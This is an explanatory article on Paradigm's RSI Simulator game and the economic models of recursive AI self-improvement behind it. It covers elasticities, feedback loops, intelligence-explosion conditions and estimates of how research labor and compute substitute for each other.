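# RSI Simulator: Paradigm's game about the economics of recursive self-improvement

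## What RSI Simulator is and the terms it uses

RSI Simulator is a free browser game about running an artificial intelligence (AI) company. The player divides spending among researchers, computing power and data, and tries to reach the point where the company's own AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating by itself. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Justin Wang and Dan Robinson of the investment firm Paradigm released the game on 11 August 2026, along with the explorer, a web tool that lets users manipulate the economic models that inspired the game.

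In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea of recursive self-improvement stayed abstract and futuristic until recently. He thinks it is plausible now because current systems can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long periods.

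If AI tools make a lab's staff 10% more productive, the lab gets a modest one-time boost. But progress keeps accelerating if each new model shortens the time it takes to develop the next. Economists have models for distinguishing these cases, and Paradigm has turned some of them into a game.

### The firm and its game

Paradigm started as a cryptocurrency investor. Matt Huang, a former partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, founded it in 2018, and it managed nearly $12 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Block's *Paradigm raises $1.2 billion fourth fund* (2026). Its fourth fund will also invest in AI and robotics, according to Paradigm's *Announcing Our Fourth Fund* (2026). Paradigm also does research and writes software. It worked with OpenAI to build EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit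 security flaws in blockchain programs.

Wang worked on the OpenAI side of EVMbench before he joined Paradigm as a research partner. In a post about joining, he listed recursive self-improvement among the things he most wanted to understand, along with measurements that could inform better policy. Paradigm has a financial interest in the subject because it has invested in AI companies, including Nous Research. But Wang and Robinson don't seem to be promoting AI stocks, since the lesson they put first is that shortages of compute or data can hold back even a very intelligent AI.

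Paradigm's release post, *RSI Simulator*, briefly describes how the game is played. The player starts from scratch and tries to build an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The player invests labor, compute and data in research and development until the lab achieves self-sustaining acceleration.

Six days later, Jack Clark described the game in *Import AI 469*, an issue of his newsletter, as "Cookie Clicker, but for the singularity." Cookie Clicker is a browser game in which players earn cookies by clicking, then spend them on grandmothers and factories that bake more cookies. Clark mentions two decisions for players: how to balance researchers against compute, and how and when to license data, which means paying the owners of text or other material for the right to train on it. He also warns that the game is hard, "but then again, so is frontier AI development."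 Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose work the game imitates, so he is better placed than most reviewers to judge whether the trade-offs feel familiar. However, his review is only two short paragraphs recommending the game, and he doesn't compare its results with events at real labs.

Most of the rules are undocumented. The release post contains no equations, prices, starting budget or description of the controls. It also leaves out how a run ends, whether a lab can go bankrupt, what a data license costs, and how capable a simulated model has to be to count as a superintelligence. So even if a formula appears in one of the papers behind the game, the game may not use it.

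The game also has a public leaderboard on *Puzzles*, Paradigm's web page of contests, with the instruction to reach AGI "as early as possible." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. On 24 August 2026 the page showed 281 players and 771 runs, fewer than three runs per player. It showed the same figures on 8 October. Possibly nobody entered a ranked run in those six weeks, but it seems more likely that the counter wasn't updating. On the same page, a contest to write the most persuasive description of a pen had 14,106 runs by 453 players, about 31 each. Rewriting a sentence presumably takes less time than running a simulated AI company, so runs per player is a poor measure of how much people liked either contest.

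### How the game differs from the explorer

The explorer is closer to the research. It lets users view and adjust all the models in one paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Someone who thinks AI will soon be much more useful to researchers, or that data will run short, can change the relevant number and see the result.

The game puts the player inside a process that unfolds over time, and its underlying model is broader than the paper. Paradigm names four further ingredients:

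- Compute-optimal training, which concerns the best way to split a given amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data.
- R&D-based growth, a family of economic models in which research effort produces new ideas, and existing ideas make later ones easier or harder to find.
- Scale-dependent algorithmic progress, the observation that some improvements in training methods depend on training with ever more compute. Paradigm credits this one to Gundlach and colleagues (2025).
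- Weak links in automation, the tasks or inputs that hold back a whole process however fast everything else becomes.

Wang and Robinson also don't explain in the post how they joined these four to the paper's models. They say the settings are "calibrated for pedagogy rather than predictive accuracy" and stress that the models' results depend heavily on such settings. The year in which a player reaches AGI is therefore not evidence of when a real company will. It may only reflect the makers' wish to keep the game interesting.

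### The paper behind the game

Nine economists wrote the main source: Tom Cunningham (who led the work), Lukas Althoff, Basil Halperin, Brian Jabarian, Andrew Koh, Arjun Ramani, Phil Trammell, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They belong to the Elasticity Institute, a recently formed research group, and most also hold university posts. Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, which tests how capable AI systems are and what risks they pose. METR provided funding and administrative support for the paper.

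The paper was already circulating in July 2026. METR (2026) published a note about it by Whitfill and Cunningham on 22 July, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites it as an Elasticity Institute technical report from that month. The game came out on 11 August, and the arXiv version of the paper is dated 15 September. Cunningham and Halperin gave Paradigm feedback, so the two projects were in contact, but the draft Wang and Robinson used may not have included every number in the September version.

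METR's staff want to forecast how capable AI will be so that they can judge the risks. AI capabilities have grown quickly for five years, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of diagrams to examine whether to expect even faster growth. The simplest diagram has human researchers improving AI training methods, with past improvements making further ones easier or harder. The next adds AI as a contributor to the research. Later diagrams add shortages of labor, compute and data, the possibility that AI gets better at AI research without getting better at much else, and finally the revenue that pays for more chips. In each diagram, an arrow runs from one quantity to another that it affects, and economists express the strength of that effect as an elasticity.

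### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input, while the other inputs stay the same. Suppose the elasticity of a lab's discoveries with respect to its number of researchers is 0.5. If the lab hires 1% more researchers and changes nothing else, it makes about 0.5% more discoveries. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 as the lab grows, the lab needs four times the researchers to get twice the discoveries, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2.

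For an output *Y* and an input *X*, the exact definition is

ε = ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X*

The elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is the slope of the curve on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. When *Y* equals *X* raised to a constant power, the slope is the same everywhere and the elasticity is that power. In practice, elasticity is rarely constant. For example, a tenth researcher may add a lot to a small team, but the ten-thousandth may add little because researchers are already waiting for chips.

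Percentages make it possible to compare inputs that have no common unit, such as researchers and graphics chips, by how much a 1% increase in each changes the pace of discovery. Elasticities along a chain of causes also multiply. If 1% better algorithms make a model 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to the pace of discovery, then 1% better algorithms add about 0.4% to that pace through the model. Wang and Robinson single out the response of discovery to AI capabilities as the elasticity that drives recursive self-improvement, in which progress feeds itself if that elasticity is large enough.

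### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

These four words mean different things, but people often use them as if they all described the same event, which confuses much of the argument about AI's future.

Feedback exists whenever a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have some feedback, so we can infer almost nothing from its presence in AI research about how fast the research will progress.

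Full automation of research refers to what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI, working autonomously, can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They say *can* because regulation or slow organizational change might keep people in jobs that machines could already do.

Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI is enough to keep the growth rate of AI capabilities rising, even if nobody adds researchers, chips or other outside inputs. If a company doubles its stock of chips and its models then improve faster, that doesn't count, because the speedup came from the added chips.

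Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No physical machine will do this, so when an equation has this result, people should probably stop trusting it at some point before that date.

To use invented numbers, suppose a lab has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, and its AI's capabilities, on some agreed scale, take twelve months to double the first time. The differences are in how long the later doublings take.

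| Pattern of growth | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | about 113 years |
| Steady exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Accelerating without an explosion | 12, 6, 4, 3 | about 35 months |
| Explosion | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | just under 24 months |

The slowing lab could have no human researchers. Its AI does everything, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the extra ability doesn't make up for it. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would lead to an explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent one. Conversely, a lab in one of the accelerating rows might still employ every researcher it started with, since the definition holds the number of staff constant and doesn't require it to be zero.

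The bottom two rows are hard to tell apart over three doublings. But in the explosion row, the total of the doubling times never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are, so capabilities must become infinite by then. In the row above, the doubling times shrink too slowly for that, so growth keeps getting faster but capabilities are still finite on any given date. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called the explosion row's pattern a "Type II" growth explosion and the other a "Type I" growth explosion. The shared name is confusing because only Type II meets the stricter definition above.

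In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth toward infinity is harder than recent economic models suggest, because each trip around the feedback loop must rapidly shrink toward taking no time at all. He thinks researchers have neglected the milder kind. The invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. In the explosion row, the twentieth doubling takes about one minute. A lab that needs a new model for each doubling would have to find an improvement, train the model and put it to work in that minute. In the milder row, the twentieth doubling still takes about eighteen days. That is extremely fast by present standards and would matter a great deal, but it isn't obviously impossible.

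The game's stated aims are a bit puzzling. In the release post, the player works toward superintelligence and self-sustaining acceleration, but the leaderboard rewards reaching AGI early. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while acceleration describes how the rate of progress changes. A lab could in principle reach AGI by buying ever more chips without its progress becoming self-sustaining, or it could begin to accelerate while its models were still well short of AGI. The game's settings may make AGI and self-sustaining acceleration happen close together, but Paradigm hasn't documented whether they do.

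### What people mean by "RSI"

RSI, the term in the game's title, has the least settled meaning of all the terms. METR finds that everyone agrees it involves feedback from what models can do to the improvement of models, but usage differs beyond that. Whitfill and Cunningham list Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong among those who have used it for any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark instead define RSI as requiring an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that "we are not there yet."

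So two people can agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It has been going on for years by the loosest definition, but by Favaro and Clark's it had not happened when they wrote. Lambert's definition depends on the growth rate, so watching who writes the code can't settle whether a lab meets it. A lab could meet Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's, because full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration.

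*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects terms from Good onward. It includes a newsletter in which Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of RSI, where an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, where AI labs become more productive and the gains compound. Cunningham found that nobody took up most of the terms in his survey after they were coined. The popular terms aren't much more stable in meaning. For example, the economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean economic growth above 20% a year, which would be extraordinary but still finite.

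The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses RSI for a compounding loop in which a system improves its own design, training or code and then uses the improved version to go further. The institute thinks this is already emerging at the leading companies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticizes words such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for lumping together very different ambitions. A chatbot that revises its own answer and a system that carries out AI research can both be called self-improving, but only the research system resembles what the game is about.

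Cunningham and his co-authors avoid the problem by using RSI in their title but not as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Paradigm uses the term more loosely. Wang and Robinson introduce recursive self-improvement as AI speeding up AI research, which is close to the broadest usage. A few paragraphs later they write that it may come "in spurts," where they clearly mean periods of self-sustaining acceleration. The broad usage would be a strange goal for a game, because real AI labs reached it some time ago.

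## How better AI speeds up AI research

AI labs already have some feedback between their AI models and their research, so the important question is how strong it is. To work that out, Cunningham and colleagues start with the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, which doesn't include AI, and then add AI that helps with the research.

### Discovery without AI

Jones built his model to explain the growth of whole economies. In it, the pace of discovery depends on how many researchers there are and how much they already know. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method lets a lab train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* doubles.

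One simple way to track *A* is to time the training of a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year on average. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller measure would also count improvements in what the models can do.

Jones's equation is

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

*Ȧ*, pronounced "A-dot," is the rate of discovery, or how fast researchers add to *A* at a given moment. *L* is the number of researchers. The two exponents are constant, so they are elasticities.

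The exponent λ measures how much a bigger staff helps. It is usually below 1 because people working at the same time often work on the same idea. If λ is 0.7, a lab that doubles its staff makes only about 62% more discoveries.

The exponent on *A*, 1−β, is the self-feedback, which measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. They can help the search, as when a new model design leads to a dozen refinements. They can also leave less to find, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first and can fix a given piece of wasteful code only once. The self-feedback is positive if the first effect is larger, zero if the two cancel out, and negative if the second is larger.

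To get the growth rate, divide both sides by *A*:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *L*^λ *A*^(−β)

With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as *A* rises whenever β is above zero, that is, whenever the self-feedback is below 1. This can happen even when past discoveries help. Suppose the self-feedback is 0.5 and *A* has quadrupled. The researchers now add twice as much to *A* each month, but to a total four times as large, so the growth rate has halved.

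### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists disagree about what counts as "ideas getting harder to find." An OECD review of the dispute uses American corn as its example. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Some would say ideas weren't getting harder to find, because the same effort kept producing the same gain. Others would say they were, because yields had risen from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, so their growth rate had slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%.

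For AI, percentage growth is the right measure, because self-sustaining acceleration means a rising growth rate. A lab that made steady absolute gains, as corn did, would be slowing down by that measure.

Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues also use percentages in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into the number of researchers and the growth each one produces, which they call research productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply.

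Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

This is less bad for the prospect of an acceleration than it sounds. Chips went through about 22 doublings over roughly 45 years, so each one took around 14% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, then β is about 0.2 and the self-feedback is about 0.8. Earlier work helped chip researchers a great deal, but not enough to keep the growth rate steady without hiring more of them.

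In corn, by contrast, the same amount of research produced the same absolute gain at every level of yield, so the self-feedback is about zero. Cunningham and colleagues describe this elasticity as well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That fits corn better than it fits the rough figure for chips, but both are below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies that reached the same conclusion about software and AI algorithms. So if people do all the research, a lab has to keep hiring just to hold its percentage growth steady.

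### Adding AI to the research

Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model of recursive self-improvement adds AI capabilities, *C*. Capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, *T*, and they now contribute to discovery alongside the human researchers. The model has these arrows:

- *A* → *Ȧ*: what the lab already knows makes new discoveries easier or harder.
- *A* → *C*: better algorithms make the AI more capable.
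- *C* → *Ȧ*: more capable AI speeds up discovery.
- *L* → *Ȧ* and *T* → *C*: researchers speed up discovery, and training compute raises capabilities.

The lab's discoveries this month also become part of the *A* that it works with next month. This closes both the self-feedback loop already in Jones's model and the core feedback loop, which goes from algorithms to capabilities to discovery. Researchers and training compute aren't part of either loop, because no arrow leads back to them. The lab's managers choose both from outside the model.

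Now suppose *A* rises by 1% while the staff and the training compute stay the same. Write ε(*Y*, *X*) for the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X*. Through the direct arrow, discovery changes by ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) percent. Through the AI, it changes by ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) percent, because elasticities multiply along a chain. Both effects happen at once, so they add up:

total = ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*)

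The same method works for larger diagrams, as long as *A* is the only variable that accumulates. The method is to multiply the elasticities along each path from *A* to *Ȧ*, then add the results.

Progress accelerates by itself if the total is greater than 1. The growth rate is *Ȧ* divided by *A*, so when *A* goes up by 1%, the growth rate rises only if *Ȧ* goes up by more than 1%. If the total is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and *A* grows exponentially. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls.

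So the core loop only has to exceed the difference between 1 and the field's self-feedback. If self-feedback is 0.8, the rough figure for chips, a core loop of a little over 0.2 would be enough. In a field like corn, the core loop would have to be greater than 1.

### A toy example

In an invented example, a lab has self-feedback of 0.2, its rate of discovery has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to AI capabilities, and its capabilities have an elasticity of 1.2 with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The core loop is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and adding the self-feedback gives a total of 0.8. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.8 − 1), or about 0.87, so the growth rate falls by about 13%.

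If AI becomes more useful to the researchers and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the core loop becomes 0.96 and the total 1.16. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.16, an increase of about 12%.

The table shows the factor by which *A* has grown in each case if growth starts at 100% a year, compounded continuously. The middle column is for a lab with a total of exactly 1.

| Years | Total 0.8 | Total 1 | Total 1.16 |
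|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 590 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | 23,000 |
| 6 | 52 | 403 | 550 million |

After a year, the three labs look so similar that telling them apart would take very good measurements, but by the fifth year the differences are obvious.

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with a total below 1 as "fizzling out," but progress can still be very fast even as it slows. After five years, the lab in the 0.8 column has algorithms 32 times as efficient as when it started, and they're still improving by 50% a year.

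With a total of 1.16, *A* becomes infinite after 6.25 years. The formula is

time to infinity = 1 / ((total − 1) × starting growth rate)

which in this case is 1 / (0.16 × 1). The answer depends heavily on how far the total is above 1. A lab with a total of 1.01 also meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but with the same starting growth rate it would take 100 years to reach infinity. So even proof that a lab had crossed the threshold wouldn't tell us whether to expect anything dramatic soon.

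Buying chips can produce a speedup that looks similar at first. Suppose the slowing lab, with its total of 0.8, doubles its training compute, and capabilities respond to compute with the same elasticity of 1.2. Its AI becomes about 2.3 times as capable, and its growth rate rises by about 52%. But each later doubling of *A* still cuts the growth rate by 13%. After three doublings, the growth rate is back to its level before the purchase, so the lab would have to keep buying chips to maintain the speedup.

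Capabilities have no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues mention two common measures: METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks that an AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They think both have flaws. But the choice of scale doesn't affect the strength of the core loop. If the toy lab squared all its capability scores, the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithms would double from 1.2 to 2.4, but the elasticity of discovery with respect to capabilities would halve from 0.5 to 0.25, so their product would still be 0.6.

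### Why the total probably won't stay constant

*A* reaches infinity after 6.25 years only if the total stays at 1.16 while algorithms become 23,000 times as efficient, then 550 million times, and so on without limit. But an elasticity is a local slope, so even a careful measurement today shows only how discovery responds to AI slightly better than today's. That is weak evidence about AI built on algorithms thousands of times as efficient.

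In the toy lab, the acceleration lasts only while the elasticity of discovery with respect to capabilities stays above two thirds. The elasticity starts at 0.8, so a fall of just one sixth would end the acceleration. This could happen if the lab ran short of human researchers or computing power for experiments, or if its AI used up the kinds of improvement it was good at finding.

The elasticity can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So a total below 1 today doesn't rule out an acceleration later. Wang and Robinson write in Paradigm's release post that this elasticity depends on other inputs and may change over time, so they want people to keep measuring it. Paradigm hasn't documented whether the elasticity changes during a run of the game.

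Cunningham and colleagues choose not to specify a formula for how people, AI and computing power combine to produce discoveries. They think the formula would depend on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from human researchers, both of which are poorly understood. Their condition requires only the elasticity, which might be measurable without that understanding. Measuring it would show whether progress is accelerating now, but would not be enough to forecast future progress.

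Progress can also accelerate forever without an explosion if the total changes. If the total stays above 1 by a fixed amount, *A* always reaches infinity in finite time. But if the total falls toward 1 quickly enough, without ever dropping below it, the growth rate keeps rising while *A* stays finite on every date. This happens, for example, when a lab's successive doublings of *A* take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on.

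### Does Good's explosion follow?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good considers a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good argues that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's argument seems right until its last step. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is better at designing machines. In the model's terms, Good has shown that there is an arrow from capabilities to discovery, and that capabilities are very high. But the condition depends on how much discovery speeds up when capabilities rise further, and we can't infer that from his premises.

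Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, that successor designs one that is 5% more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the first.

Good wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" How much each machine can improve on the last presumably depends on those principles, so his reasonable caution about them is hard to square with his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

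Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement," begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by quoting Good's argument. But he treats the explosion as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment," meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. This is much closer to the economists' question, and he describes it as an open problem.

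Jones's model supports a better argument for Good's conclusion. Suppose machines do all the research, and algorithms that are 1% more efficient are worth as much to the lab as 1% more researchers. The core loop then has strength λ, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers. The total is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β.

On the chip figures, λ is about five times β. Under these assumptions, AI research with the same returns as chip research would lead to an intelligence explosion, even though Bloom and colleagues use chips as their main example of ideas getting harder to find. Falling research productivity alone therefore doesn't refute Good's argument, because the machines may be improving faster than the problems are getting harder.

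The result for corn is the opposite. Its β is about 1, and λ is normally no more than 1, so a field of AI research with corn's returns would at best grow exponentially, even if machines did all the research. Whether Good's conclusion holds could therefore depend on the field, even with equally intelligent machines. Even the favorable case assumes that better algorithms can fully substitute for more researchers, but both human and AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas.

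## Researchers and experimental compute

Paradigm's first lesson is that "weak links dominate," meaning that shortages can hold back even a very intelligent AI. An AI doing research might have to wait for chips to run its experiments or, if it had poor judgement about which experiments to run, for people with better judgement. How much a shortage matters depends on whether the lab can substitute something else.

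### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it mostly can't. A bakery that runs out of butter can use margarine, but a bakery with one small oven can't bake much more bread by buying more flour.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises 1% relative to another, a firm that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent less of it relative to the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

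The standard formula with a fixed σ is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. It combines research labor, *L*, and experimental compute, *E*, into R&D effort, *R*:

*R* = [*a* *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*) *E*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*L* includes the work of both human and AI researchers, and *a* is the weight on labor. The formula divides by zero when σ is 1, so economists use its limit, *L*^*a* *E*^(1−*a*), known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

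Suppose *a* is one half, and *L* and *E* both start at 1, so effort is also 1. The lab then gets ten times as much labor but no more compute. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and effort rises to

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.82

Infinite labor would remove only the first term in the sum, so effort can never pass 2. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and effort rises to

(0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √1)² = 4.33

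This time there is no ceiling. The gap between the two cases widens quickly as labor grows:

| Research labor | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

σ determines how the strength of the core feedback loop changes as AI labor becomes plentiful. At the start, 1% more labor adds 0.5% to effort in all three columns. After the tenfold increase, another 1% of labor adds only 0.09% if σ is 0.5, but 0.76% if σ is 2. A shortage of chips could therefore end a self-sustaining acceleration if σ is low.

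The two cases also call for opposite spending. For a player with ten units of labor and one of compute, if σ is 0.5, doubling labor would raise effort by 5% and doubling compute would raise it by 83%. If σ is 2, doubling labor would raise effort by 73% and doubling compute would raise it by 21%.

Prices matter too. When labor and compute are complements, cheaper labor is a reason to spend a larger share of the research budget on compute. Suppose a unit of each costs the same until AI cuts the price of labor to a tenth. If σ is 0.5, the cheapest way to produce any given amount of effort is then to spend 76% of the budget on compute. If σ is 2, it is to spend 91% on labor.

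Paradigm describes the inputs as complementary, which suggests that players should keep them roughly in balance. Players have to find the right ratio by experimenting.

### Evidence from four labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for research at leading AI companies. Its data consists of 27 observations, each covering one year at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that would be evidence that compute can substitute for people.

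When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the usual way, by the number of calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

But the largest models grew enormously in the same years, and a lab may learn what it needs only from experiments close in size to its largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version whose input is the number of such near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. An experiment of that size became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

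Whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements matters greatly for an intelligence explosion. In a case where machines do all the research and the returns match the chip industry's, self-feedback is about 0.8 and the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort is 1. With substitutes, the total approaches 1.8 as AI labor grows, well above the threshold of 1. With complements and a fixed number of experiments, the core loop eventually fades to zero, leaving only the self-feedback of 0.8. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require self-feedback alone to exceed 1, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI. They find this fairly implausible.

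At a σ of exactly 1, the core loop keeps only a fraction of its strength, equal to labor's share of research spending. A compute shortage can therefore prevent an explosion without imposing a hard ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Whitfill guess that OpenAI spends about two thirds of its research money on compute. That would cut the returns to research by a factor of three, enough to push all their estimates for AI software below the threshold.

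The data aren't good enough to choose between 2.58 and zero. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each lab's research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates aren't affected, because the method uses only changes. However, the assumption means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate near zero could be "badly wrong".

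Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with only DeepMind's data, with only the years since 2020, and in several other ways. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems a bit generous, because one alternative way of calculating compute prices lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements rather than substitutes. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed close to zero or below it in every test.

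Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call these findings inconclusive in the 2026 paper behind the game. They mention the quality of the data and a more basic problem, that nobody knows whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow. The estimate near zero is the relevant one if they do, and 2.58 is if they don't.

### Could labs get by with fewer experiments?

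Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most detailed case that they could. It starts from a skeptical argument that uses estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that unlimited researchers of unlimited intelligence could speed up AI progress only five- or sixfold. The full range of economic estimates, converted the same way, gives maximum speedups from about twofold to a hundredfold.

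Forethought finds any ceiling below 10 implausible. With abundant labor, a lab could design its experiments better, run them at a smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and tune every layer of its software. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent to most of this. The factory estimates also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. When other forecasters asked eight AI researchers to imagine every researcher at a lab being as good as its best, their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast as with median researchers.

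Forethought's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. It thinks a σ in that range would make little difference early in an acceleration, while AI labor is still within about a thousand times the human contribution. Whether the difference is small is a matter of judgment, since at a thousand times the labor, the formula gives effort of about 10 if σ is 0.83 and 32 if σ is 1.

A different argument seems stronger to me than any guess about σ. Labs use chips to run experiments, and if algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. When labor and experiments both double, effort doubles whatever σ is, so the bottleneck disappears.

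Skeptics reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Better algorithms improve the lab's largest training runs just as much as its experiments, so the number of experiments near that scale stays the same. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the skeptics. It reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

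Forethought answers that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which left enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a very low σ. In the worked example with a σ of 0.5, a lab that lost half its experiments would need infinite labor just to keep effort at 1. The skeptics' best response is that labs may have begun the decade with more experiments than their few researchers could use.

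There is now some direct evidence that AI can get the same research results with less experimental compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, with 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Measured by the compute needed to reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient.

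If that skill carried over to a real lab, it would act like extra experimental compute. In the example with ten times the labor and a σ of 0.5, multiplying *E* by 2.3 raises effort from 1.82 to 3.74 and its ceiling from 2 to 4.6. Effort would still have a limit because the inputs are complementary, but the limit would rise as the AI got better at choosing experiments.

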